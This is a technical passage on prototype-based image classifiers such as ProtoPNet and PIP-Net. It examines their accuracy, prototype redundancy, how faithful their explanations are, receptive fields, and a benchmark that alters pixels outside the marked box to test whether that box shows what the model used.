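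That network still labelled 88.16% of the test photographs correctly. A network can therefore be accurate even when its patch prototypes mark nearly the same place as each other and follow no particular part of the bird. The transformer probably contributes to the low scores, because it mixes patch vectors, so the vector for a patch of background can contain evidence about the bird.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the redundancy to neural collapse. Late in training, a network can keep reducing its penalty for wrong labels by making the vectors of a class more alike, and in the limit they all converge on the class average. If every cell of every cardinal photograph had the same vector, all the cardinal prototypes would converge on that vector too, and none could single out a head or a wing. Real networks stop short of this limit, so the argument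 explains why prototypes become redundant better than it explains how redundant they become.

Jia and colleagues keep the prototypes of a class from coinciding by forcing them to be perpendicular to each other in latent space. Two perpendicular prototypes can still both respond to a bird's head, so the method also adds one penalty for responses that spread over the image and another for responses that overlap.

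### PIP-Net

Another weakness of the cluster loss is that it groups patches by class label even when they look nothing alike. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained on the labels "happy" and "sad" could use a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, since the labels don't require it to tell them apart. PIP-Net avoids this by learning its prototypes before it uses any labels.

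A prototype in PIP-Net is one channel of the feature map, which holds one number for each cell of the grid. The feature map has 768 channels with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 2,048 with ResNet-50. A softmax across the channels makes the numbers in each cell add up to 1, so each number can serve as the probability that the patch belongs to that channel's prototype. A prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its highest value in any cell. Nauta and colleagues changed the networks' last layers to give a finer grid, with 26 × 26 cells for ConvNeXt and 28 × 28 for ResNet.

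In pretraining, the network receives two altered copies of the same image, with changes small enough that a person would still consider the copies similar. If z′ and z″ are the vectors of the same patch in the two copies, the alignment loss is

L_A = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″),

where the sum runs over all H × W cells. With only two channels, a patch encoded as (1, 0) in both copies has a loss of 0. A patch encoded as (0.5, 0.5) in both has a loss of 0.69, even though its two vectors agree perfectly. The loss therefore pushes each patch to belong clearly to one prototype, and to the same one in both copies.

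The network could cheat by assigning every patch of every image to one channel. A second loss, based on the function tanh, prevents this:

L_T = −(1/D) Σ_d log(tanh(Σ_b p_bd) + ε).

Here D is the number of channels and p_bd is the presence score of prototype d in image b of the current batch. The loss is high for any prototype that appears in no image of the batch. Since tanh levels off near 1, further appearances of a common prototype such as sky barely reduce the loss.

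After ten rounds of pretraining, the network trains for 60 more with class labels. A class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight. During training, the network applies log(o² + 1) to each class score o before the softmax. This reduces the reward for large weights, so most weights shrink to zero. On CUB, 99.3% of the weights in the ConvNeXt version are zero, and 495 prototypes remain in use. On average, a prediction involves ten of these prototypes, four of which support the predicted class.

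PIP-Net scores each species by summing the evidence from its parts in the photograph, and no part lowers the score. A photograph with none of the known parts scores close to zero for every class, so PIP-Net can abstain. ProtoPNet's softmax, in contrast, always divides a total probability of 1 among its classes.

Nauta and colleagues tested abstention with thresholds set to accept 95% of images from each model's own dataset. The model for cat and dog breeds wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. The bird model wrongly accepted 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of cat and dog photographs. But cars and cats are easy for a bird classifier to reject. A bird of an unknown species would share many parts with the known ones, so the model would probably abstain less often.

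PIP-Net's prototypes appear to be much purer than ProtoPNet's. For each prototype, Nauta and colleagues took the ten best-matching image patches and checked how often they contained the centre of the same annotated body part. Purity on the test images was 0.93 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt and 0.65 with ResNet, against 0.46 for ProtoPNet with ResNet. Much of this advantage may come from PIP-Net's finer grid. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) ran PIP-Net on a standard 7 × 7 grid with most of the network frozen, and purity fell to 0.34.

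Janusz and colleagues also point out that PIP-Net's prototypes may not correspond to any real training patch, because the method has no projection step. The method shows the patches that activate a channel most strongly, the kind of example that Chen and colleagues objected to in other networks. PIP-Net does use the channel in its decision, but a viewer has to infer from the displayed patches what the channel responds to.

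### Prototypes as cluster averages

Zhu and colleagues deal with redundancy by separating the search for prototypes from classification. They call their prototypes non-parametric because they compute them directly from patch vectors by clustering, rather than training them as parameters.

Their system passes the training images through a frozen DINOv2 network and removes the background patches. For each class, it then sorts the remaining patches into K groups (three or five in the experiments) to maximize the total similarity between patches and their prototypes. Every patch must belong to exactly one group, and the groups must be about equal in size. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its group's patches, and the process repeats with the next batch of images.

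Keeping the groups equal in size prevents one prototype from covering the whole bird. The finished classifier scored only 9.25% on CUB without the constraints on the groups, and 64.29% without background removal. The equal-size constraint is an odd assumption, though, since a sparrow's wing covers far more patches than its beak. Some groups will probably contain only a piece of a large part, or several small parts together.

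To classify an image, the system takes the cosine similarity between each prototype and its best-matching patch. The score for a class is a weighted average of these similarities over the class's own prototypes, so the prototypes of other species don't directly affect it. With the original DINOv2 features, accuracy was 77.96%. Zhu and colleagues then kept the prototypes fixed, inserted a new transformer block and trained it with two losses, one that penalises wrong labels and one that pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype. This raised accuracy to about 91%.

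With five prototypes per class, the new method had a consistency of 66.40% and a distinctiveness of 94.45%, compared with a distinctiveness of 11.99% for ProtoPNet on the same network. The new method improved the explanations far more than the accuracy, which was 90.82%, compared with 88.16% for ProtoPNet.

A cluster average, like the k-means centres of Angelov and colleagues, does not correspond to an actual image, so Zhu and colleagues show the nearest training patch. If the classifier still uses the average to compute the score, the displayed patch only approximates the vector used.

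### What patch prototypes cost in accuracy

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues posted in 2018 and published in 2019, lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on cropped CUB photographs compared with the same networks without prototypes. The largest loss was with ResNet-152, which scored 78.0% with prototypes and 81.5% without. Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks by 1.5 and 2.9 points. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8% but required three sets of prototypes.

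More recent comparisons show similar or smaller losses, and sometimes a gain. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each class a fixed set of perpendicular directions before training, so the network only has to learn to align patches with them. ProtoQuant learns a shared list of patch vectors from a frozen network and scores classes much as PIP-Net does. Each row of the table compares an ordinary network with a prototype version built on the same architecture.

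| Study | Network | Dataset | Ordinary | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carretero and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Carretero and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CUB | 72.6% | 80.8% |
| Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Janusz and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CUB | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Janusz and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.85% | 77.86% |
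| Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 84.14% | 82.87% |

The gains that Carretero and colleagues report depend heavily on their baselines. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scored 72.6% on CUB, while the one in the ProtoQuant paper scored 84.5%, higher even than Carretero and colleagues' prototype version. Cropping may explain part of the gap, since *DisParQ* (2026), a study of part discovery, reproduced one of ProtoQuant's CUB results on photographs cropped to the bird. *DisParQ* also notes that ProtoQuant's "frozen" networks had first been fine-tuned on the target dataset.

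Tables that rank many prototype methods need similar caution. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2% in a comparison they describe as aligned by network, with ConvNeXt-Tiny as the baseline. Chen and colleagues reported the same figure for ProtoPNet with the much older ResNet-34. If Carretero and colleagues took the figure from that paper, part of ProtoPNet's apparent deficit is due to its older network.

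The pretrained network now affects accuracy more than the choice of prototype method does. ProtoPNet's accuracy rose from about 80% originally to 88% with DINOv2. *Diverse by Design* (2026) kept DenseNet-161 and ten prototypes per class but changed how the prototypes are formed, and reached 81.7%, only 1.6 points above the original ProtoPNet on that network. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, reached 92.6% with a very large version of DINOv2. Accuracy fell to 91.9% when the network had to encode each part of the bird from that part's pixels alone. With the same restriction and a smaller DINOv2, it fell to 90.7%, about the same as the method of Zhu and colleagues.

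Reported accuracy can also depend on having many prototypes. ProtoQuant scored 87.76% on CUB when every class could use all the prototypes, but only 67.21% when each class kept its ten strongest. Further training raised the ten-prototype version to 86.07%. Outside fine-grained datasets, PIP-Net scored 85% on 158 ImageNet classes, against 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. ProtoQuant's ImageNet results suggest that newer methods have narrowed that gap, to between one and three points for the two networks in the table.

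### What the maximum discards

ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and the method of Zhu and colleagues all keep only the best match for each prototype. This lets them point to one place in the image, but it loses how many times a part occurs. Suppose two species differ only in whether they have one pale wing bar or two, and a wing-bar prototype produces the following scores in four cells.

| Image | Cell scores | Maximum | Average |
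|---|---|---|---|
| One bar | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Two bars, side by side | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Two bars, far apart | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 2 |

The maximum is the same for all three images. The average differs between one bar and two, but not between the two arrangements. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge the maximum's limitation and warn that PIP-Net may not suit datasets in which classes differ only in the number of parts.

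Each prototype's maximum is also found independently of the others. The head and wing that support a label could come from two different birds in the same photograph, or the head could lie below the feet, and the total would not change as long as the cell vectors stayed the same. In practice the vectors would change somewhat, because each one also encodes the cell's surroundings. Arrangement can therefore have some effect on the score, but the explanation attributes each match to a single patch and does not show the effect of arrangement.

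Carretero and colleagues tested the effect of replacing average pooling with the maximum in an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.6% on CUB and from 87.8% to 75.7% on Stanford Cars, a set of 196 car models. Once they added the rest of their method, the maximum did better than the average on CUB (85.6% against 84.0%) and about as well on Stanford Cars (90.3% against 90.4%). A network can evidently learn features that make up for the information lost by taking the maximum on these datasets, where every bird and every car has its parts in the same places.

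A model can instead score combinations of parts directly, as ProtoArgNet does with prototypes for arrangements of parts. Tomczyk and colleagues divide each object into six parts and add a term for each pair, computed from those two parts alone. On CUB, the pair terms raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where the individual parts left the most doubt between two species. However, the network encodes each part as if it were at the centre of the image, so the pair terms appear to capture how two parts look together rather than their relative positions.

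## What it means for an example-based explanation to be faithful

The arrangement of a bird's parts can affect ProtoPNet's scores, yet the explanation credits each match to a single patch. Whether this makes the explanation unfaithful depends on what "faithful" means. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Their paper is about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to images.

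Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need one. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights would go with the right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system chose its answers.

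Some researchers use "fidelity" to mean how often a simple explanatory model reproduces the original model's decisions. A nearest-neighbour twin could have high fidelity in this sense, agreeing with the network on almost every label, even though the network never used the twin's neighbours.

### Case, score and region fidelity

The fidelity of an example-based explanation can be divided into three parts. Case fidelity is whether the classifier used the example shown to make its decision. Score fidelity is how much of the decision the examples shown account for. Region fidelity is whether the marked pixels are the ones that produced the similarity score.

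*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes three parts of a ProtoPNet explanation. Projection ties each prototype to a training case, the similarity score multiplied by the prototype's weight gives its relevance to the decision, and an enlarged map of the similarity scores shows where the prototype matched the image. If the map were wrong, the relevance value would still be correct.

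The table applies the three questions to four kinds of example.

| Example shown | Case fidelity | Score fidelity | Region fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour that voted | Yes | One vote out of k | No region marked |
| Neighbour fetched afterwards for an ordinary classifier | No | None | No region marked |
| Decoded prototype | Yes for the vector, no for the picture | Partial, and a close match adds almost nothing | No region marked |
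| Projected patch prototype | Yes | One weighted score among many | Region marked, but not guaranteed |

Case fidelity requires only that a case took part in the prediction, not that removing it would change the result. For example, if 12 of 20 neighbours vote for the winning species and one of them is removed, the 21st neighbour takes its place and the species still wins with at least 11 votes.

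A neighbouring training image retrieved after the prediction fails even this test. The network was trained on that image, but also on every other training image, so its role in training is no reason to show it in particular. Twin-systems retrieve more relevant neighbours, but they have the same problem.

It is harder to judge whether a decoded prototype is faithful. Li and colleagues describe their explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes", and the network does compare the input with the stored vector. But the picture is a decoder's rendering of that vector, not a training image.

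When a network computes class scores from weighted distances to prototypes, how much a prototype accounts for depends on whether one imagines deleting its term or replacing the match with a poor one. In one example, the network gives a handwritten 6 a 99.99% probability of being a 6, and the three nearest prototypes all look like 6s. A perfect match has a distance of zero, so it would add nothing to any class's total, and the distant prototypes contribute most to the totals. The near prototypes still matter, because the total for 6 would have fallen sharply if they had been far away.

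A projected patch prototype has no such ambiguity about its source, because its vector is exactly that of one cell in a training photograph.

### What five neighbours and ten prototypes leave out

Suppose that 12 of a photograph's 20 nearest neighbours are clay-coloured sparrows. Nguyen and colleagues' display shows the viewer five of the 12 and a confidence of 60%. All five contributed votes to the prediction, so case fidelity is perfect. But they account for only a quarter of the 20 votes, and the display shows none of the eight neighbours from other classes.

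Those eight might all be Brewer's sparrows, or they might belong to eight different species. The vote would be fairly close in the first case and lopsided in the second, but the display would be identical. The percentage helps somewhat, because 60% is a majority, so no other species can have more votes. But if the winning species had 35%, or seven votes, another could have six.

The voting rule also affects score fidelity. Suppose five neighbours have similarity 0.9 and another 15 have similarity 0.8. If the classifier weights each vote by exp(s/0.07), where s is the similarity, the first five get 58% of the total weight. The viewer sees the same five photographs whichever voting rule the classifier uses, even though their share of the vote changes.

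ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Its explanation for the clay-coloured sparrow presents the sum of that species' ten weighted scores as its total score, or logit. The sum leaves out the other 1,990 prototypes, so it is exact only if their weights for the sparrow are zero. Chen and colleagues train those weights to be close to zero, but small weights add up. If each were −0.001 and each score were 1, together they would lower the logit by about 2.

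Even an exact logit, such as 20 for the clay-coloured sparrow, doesn't determine the probability, because softmax also uses the logits of the other 199 species.

| Logits of the other 199 species | Probability of clay-coloured sparrow | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 99.1% | Clay-coloured sparrow |
| Brewer's sparrow 21, the rest 10 | 26.8% | Brewer's sparrow |

The ten scores for the clay-coloured sparrow are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from prototypes that the viewer hasn't seen. In their worked example, Chen and colleagues show the scores for another class beside those for the predicted class. This helps the viewer compare the predicted class with one rival, but not with the other 198.

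Tomczyk and colleagues report differences between classes instead. For each part of the object, and for each pair of parts, their explanation gives the contribution to the predicted class minus the average contribution to the next three classes. With six parts and 15 pairs, the explanation has at most 21 numbers, which add up exactly to the predicted class's lead over the average of those three classes. The explanation is short and has high score fidelity, but the average can hide a small lead over one class, since leads of 1, 10 and 10 average 7.

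### How many scores guarantee a label

One way to make score fidelity precise is to ask whether the scores shown are enough to guarantee the label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) does this with abductive explanations, an idea from formal methods. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input such that every input with those facts gets the same label. Soria and colleagues use similarity scores as the facts, where earlier work usually used pixel values.

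They illustrate the problem with a network that has five prototypes and distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

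Images A and B both get 115 points for royal penguin, but A gets 47 for emperor penguin and B gets 137, so the network labels A a royal and B an emperor. The highest individual score in both images is the 8 for a royal beak, so an explanation that shows only that score fits both equally well.

To find a sufficient explanation, the algorithm lists scores from the highest down. After each addition, it assumes that every unlisted score lies between zero and the lowest listed score, at whichever value most favours a rival class. It stops when no rival can outscore the predicted class under this assumption.

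For image A, two scores are enough to guarantee the label. Once the list includes the 3 for the emperor neck patch, no unlisted score can exceed 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is then 3 for the emperor beak, 3 for the back and belly and 0 for the royal crests, and royal still scores higher, 95 to 81. The neck patch score therefore secures the royal label even though it is evidence for the emperor.

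That ceiling exists only if the viewer knows that the list contains the highest scores among all prototypes. A sheet with the ten prototypes of one species doesn't provide it, because a prototype of another species might have scored higher.

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many scores the algorithm needed on average.

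| Dataset | All images | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in sample |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On CUB, a guarantee required about 239 scores, whereas the usual explanation has ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that, for the models they used, nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are "misleading, or optimistic".

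That conclusion depends on a very demanding standard. The algorithm lets all the unlisted scores take their worst values at once, and perhaps no photograph could produce such a combination. For real photographs, fewer scores might be enough.

Soria and colleagues tried to rule out some of the impossible combinations with the triangle inequality. If a cell is 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 1.0 from a second, the cell must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the second, so its similarity score with the second is between 0.60 and 0.80. On CIFAR-10, where the feature map had only one cell, this reduced the average explanation from 41.4 scores to 8.7.

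On CUB, the method has to put limits on each of 49 cells, and the average explanation contained 10,653 pairs of a cell and a prototype. The average was 671 for correctly labelled birds and 98,000, every possible pair, for wrongly labelled ones. Using geometry can make explanations much shorter when there is only one cell to consider, but explanations of birds are still long.

A correctly labelled car needed 12.3 scores on average, not many more than the usual ten, while a wrongly labelled one needed 140.6. An unusually long explanation could therefore be a sign that a label is doubtful. This gap also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure faithfulness by degree and, where possible, separately for individual inputs. They argue that a strict yes-or-no standard is unproductive because every explanation simplifies the model, so critics can nearly always find an input where the explanation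 fails.

The number of scores needed also depends on the architecture. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) applied the same top-down algorithm to five architectures trained on CUB, with accuracies between 81.4% and 86.8%. ProtoPNet needed 314 scores on average. A version with bell-shaped clusters as prototypes needed 95, ProtoPool (whose classes share prototypes) 67, TesNet (which compares vectors by angle) 58, and PIP-Net 18.

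PIP-Net's low figure follows from its design. Its weights are never negative and most are zero, so the few prototypes with a nonzero weight for the predicted class determine that class's total exactly. Each presence score is at most 1, which limits how much an unlisted prototype can add to a rival class's total. The advantage was smaller on Oxford Flowers, where the same algorithm needed 135 scores for PIP-Net and 199 for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's count on CUB also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 around the mean of 18.

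Even a complete guarantee of this kind covers only the scores, so it would still hold if every box in the explanation were in the wrong place.

### Whether it is safer to mark no region

Whole-image explanations have no boxes to misplace, and there is an argument that this makes them safer:

1. An explanation misleads people about a model only if it implies something false about the computation.
2. A box implies that the pixels inside it produced the score.
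3. This can be false, because pixels outside the box can affect the score.
4. A whole image without marks implies nothing about which pixels mattered.

It would follow that a whole image can't mislead anyone about regions, while a patch can.

The second and third premises seem right. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, and Elhadri and colleagues list spatial misalignment among the open problems of part-prototype models. But the first premise is too broad. It would make a blank screen the safest explanation, because a blank screen implies nothing false about the computation. An explanation also has to be informative, and leaving out the region makes it less informative.

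The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. It may hold for the photograph itself, but it doesn't hold for what people infer from it. Someone who compares a sparrow with five other sparrows will look for shared markings and may well conclude that the match came from the head. If it came mostly from the twigs in the background, the viewer now has a false belief about which region mattered, even though the explanation didn't mark one.

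A viewer's guess is harder to test than a box. A researcher can test a box by changing the pixels outside it and checking whether the score changes. To test a guess, the researcher would first have to find out what it was, and different viewers might guess differently.

On the other hand, a wrong box misleads everyone in the same direction and appears to come from the model, while a viewer who is only guessing may be less certain. This supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument, that an unmarked photograph is better than a box known to be wrong but not better than one that has passed a reasonable test.

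The objection to unmarked photographs also applies to patches, on a smaller scale. As Elhadri and colleagues point out, a match between two patches doesn't specify whether the model responded to colour, shape or texture, and a rectangle often contains several features. A viewer who sees a box around a striped brown head still has to guess whether the stripes or the brown mattered.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

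Supporters of patch prototypes can reply that their explanations don't need this kind of caution because they are faithful by construction. Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification". Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such claims unchecked. Researchers also considered attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of an input, inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on whether those weights were faithful explanations.

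The claim does hold for case fidelity, since ProtoPNet compares the input with real training patches before choosing a label.

ProtoPNet's explanations are faithful in the sense of score fidelity only if they include the complete set of scores. Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two reasons imply that all 2,000 scores and their weights determine the label, and that anyone can calculate each prototype's contribution, but not that ten scores are enough to explain the label.

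The third reason comes closest to region fidelity, but the construction does not guarantee it. Even the size of the box depends on a chosen threshold. Chen and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile, while *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), which tests whether such boxes are accurate, describes the same procedure with the 90th percentile. Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile doubles the box's minimum area without changing any score.

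Tomczyk and colleagues use "faithful by construction" in a stricter sense. They call an explanation region-faithful if nothing outside a region affects the evidence that the explanation attributes to it. Unlike ProtoPNet, their network can guarantee this, because it computes each term of the decision only from the part, or pair of parts, to which the explanation attributes that term.

However, it lacks ProtoPNet's case fidelity. The network scores the input against prototypes that are learned vectors, while the explanation shows each part of the input beside the same part in training images of the predicted class. Those images illustrate the decision but weren't used to make it.

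## Whether the marked patch is what the model used

ProtoPNet computes a similarity score from one cell of the feature map. Showing the match as a box on the photograph assumes that the cell describes the part directly underneath it, but nothing in the network enforces this. The accuracy of the box therefore depends on how much of the photograph can influence the cell, and how much does in practice.

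### How much of the photograph one cell can depend on

Each layer of a convolutional network computes every output from a small window of its input. The window is k positions wide, and it moves by s positions (the stride) from one output to the next. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that after L layers the receptive field of one cell has a width in pixels of

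r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_(l−1),

where l runs from 1 to L. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, so the same small window reaches farther across the photograph in later layers.

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, each with a window three positions wide and a stride of 1. They form five blocks, each ending in a pooling layer with a window two positions wide and a stride of 2.

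| Block | Convolutional layers | Pixels between positions | Width added by convolution | Width added by pooling | Receptive field so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 8 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 96 | 16 | 212 |

In the fifth block, for example, each convolutional layer adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels. ProtoPNet's two extra layers have windows one position wide, so they add nothing.

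A cell that corresponds to a displayed square of 32 × 32 pixels can therefore depend on 212 × 212 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. For the central cell, that is 90% of the photograph, compared with 2% for the displayed square. ProtoPNet's smallest box, at about 2,500 pixels, is an eighteenth of the area that can affect the central cell.

Cells near the edge can depend on fewer pixels because part of their receptive field falls outside the photograph. A corner cell can depend on 122 × 122 pixels, or 30% of the photograph. The average over all 49 cells is 52.5%. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports the same figure for VGG-16. It gives about 70% for VGG-19 and 100% for most of the other networks used in patch-prototype models. In ResNet-50, the field is 483 pixels wide, so every cell can depend on every pixel.

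Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses the result.

### Pixels that can affect a score and pixels that do

Most pixels in a receptive field have little influence. Araujo and colleagues explain that pixels near the centre have more paths through the network to the cell. For example, with a single line of pixels and three layers whose windows are three positions wide, seven pixels can affect the output, and they have, in order, 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to it. If every path had the same weight, the middle pixel would count seven times as much as either end pixel.

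Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence follows a bell-shaped curve. The area with real influence, which they call the effective receptive field, takes up only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

The receptive-field calculation partly supports ProtoPNet's display. In VGG-16, the centre of a cell's receptive field coincides with the centre of its 32 × 32 square, so pixels in the square should have the most influence on average. But a trained network doesn't weight all paths equally, and a strong pattern 60 pixels away can matter more than a weak one at the centre, so the calculation can't show which pixels mattered in a particular photograph.

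Carmichael and colleagues object that the display rule ignores the network's architecture. They give the example of transposing the feature map, which swaps its rows and columns. Because ProtoPNet takes the maximum over all the cells, every score and label would stay the same, but a box in the top right corner would move to the bottom left. Nobody builds a network this way, but the example shows that the scores alone don't determine where the box belongs. They also warn that smoothly enlarging a coarse grid gives non-experts the impression that the network scored individual pixels.

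Some papers still claim exact localisation. Carretero and colleagues describe the image patch at a channel's maximum as the "exact evidence" for that channel's contribution. The vector in the winning cell is exact evidence in this sense, but the patch is too only if nothing outside it affects that vector.

### Changing the photograph outside the box

If the box marks what the model used, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the prototype's score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues test this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they find the prototype with the highest score and draw its box. They then alter only the pixels outside the box to try to lower that score.

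Sacha and colleagues use projected gradient descent to find a damaging alteration. This method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, changes the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats. The benchmark takes 40 steps, with changes capped at 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total. They chose this kind of attack because it lets them control which pixels change and by how much, without altering the photograph too heavily.

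Their 90th-percentile box is larger than ProtoPNet's own, which makes the test more lenient, since it leaves the attack fewer pixels to work with.

They compare the original and altered photographs in four ways:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- Activation change is the fall in the prototype's highest score, as a percentage of the original score.
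- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than the attacked one.
- Accuracy change is the fall in the percentage of photographs that the model labels correctly.

They tested four models on CUB, all built on ResNet-34, and averaged the results of three training runs for each. ProtoTree, the only one not introduced earlier, uses its prototypes as the questions in a decision tree.

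| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |

Activation change is the most direct evidence against the boxes. ProtoPNet's top score fell by almost a quarter on average, although the attack changed no pixel inside the box. The attack also had to lower the maximum over all cells, so weakening the boxed cell had little effect on the top score if another cell scored nearly as high.

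The other three measures are harder to interpret. Suppose the box marks a bird's head. The attack can alter the wings, and prototypes for wings should respond to that, so a change of label doesn't prove that the box on the head was wrong. Rank change depends on how many prototypes a model has. Carmichael and colleagues list about 200 for ProtoPool and ProtoTree on CUB and 2,000 for ProtoPNet and TesNet, so a fall of 13 places is proportionally much larger in ProtoTree than in ProtoPNet.

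A location change of 24% could mean that a box 80 pixels wide moved sideways by 11 pixels in every photograph, or that the box moved somewhere completely different in a quarter of the photographs and stayed in place in the rest. The box can also move when the top score doesn't change, because the percentile rule uses the whole map, including cells that legitimately depend on the altered pixels.

### Why some models resist the attack better

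TesNet's top score barely fell. When Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the loss terms that distinguish it from ProtoPNet, it did about as well, with activation changes of 2.2% and 1.6%. They suggest that the drop is small because of TesNet's similarity function, which projects a cell's vector onto the prototype, whereas ProtoPNet's takes the logarithm of a ratio of distances.

ProtoPNet's formula is so steep for close matches that the score falls 24%, from 3.93 to 3.00, when the squared distance grows only from 0.020 to 0.052. Some of ProtoPNet's poor result may come from this magnification of small changes in the cell's vector. The box is still an unreliable guide to what the model used, because the classifier uses the magnified score, but activation change is a poor measure of how much outside information reaches the cell.

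The underlying network also matters. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's activation change was 7.0% and TesNet's was 1.0%. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG's narrower receptive field. That is plausible, but the two networks differ in many other ways. The problem occurs with cars as well as birds. On Stanford Cars, ProtoPNet's activation change was 28.4%, and its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 78.1%.

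Janusz and colleagues applied the benchmark to newer models, including three that use vision transformers. Transformers mix information from all the patches, so one might expect the boxes to do badly.

| Model with a vision transformer | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | 0.37% | 0.11% | 13.66 | 83.66%, 67.21% |
| ProtoViT | 21.68% | 2.92% | 1.28 | 85.40%, 82.80% |
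| ProtoQuant | 20.30% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.21%, 84.86% |

ProtoQuant's score hardly changed. Janusz and colleagues think that the transformer's global attention makes it stable, but the scoring formula may also help. ProtoQuant passes its similarities through a sharp softmax. Once a score is close to 1, a moderate change in the vector barely lowers it, and the gradient is close to zero, so it gives the attack little guidance. The formula can't be the whole explanation, since ProtoQuant with a ConvNeXt network uses the same one and has an activation change of 6.80%.

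InfoDisent has nearly perfect results for location and activation because the attack barely changed the top prototype's box or score. Yet the attack changed many labels and lowered accuracy by more than 16 points, so a decision can be very unstable even when the box for one prototype is stable.

### Training a network to rely on the marked area

Sacha and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the network to depend less on the rest of the photograph. During training, each photograph goes through the network twice. The first pass produces a similarity map s for a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class. The program then blanks everything outside the area above the map's 90th percentile, and the second pass produces a new map s̄. An additional loss penalises the difference:

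L_align = ‖s − s̄‖₂.

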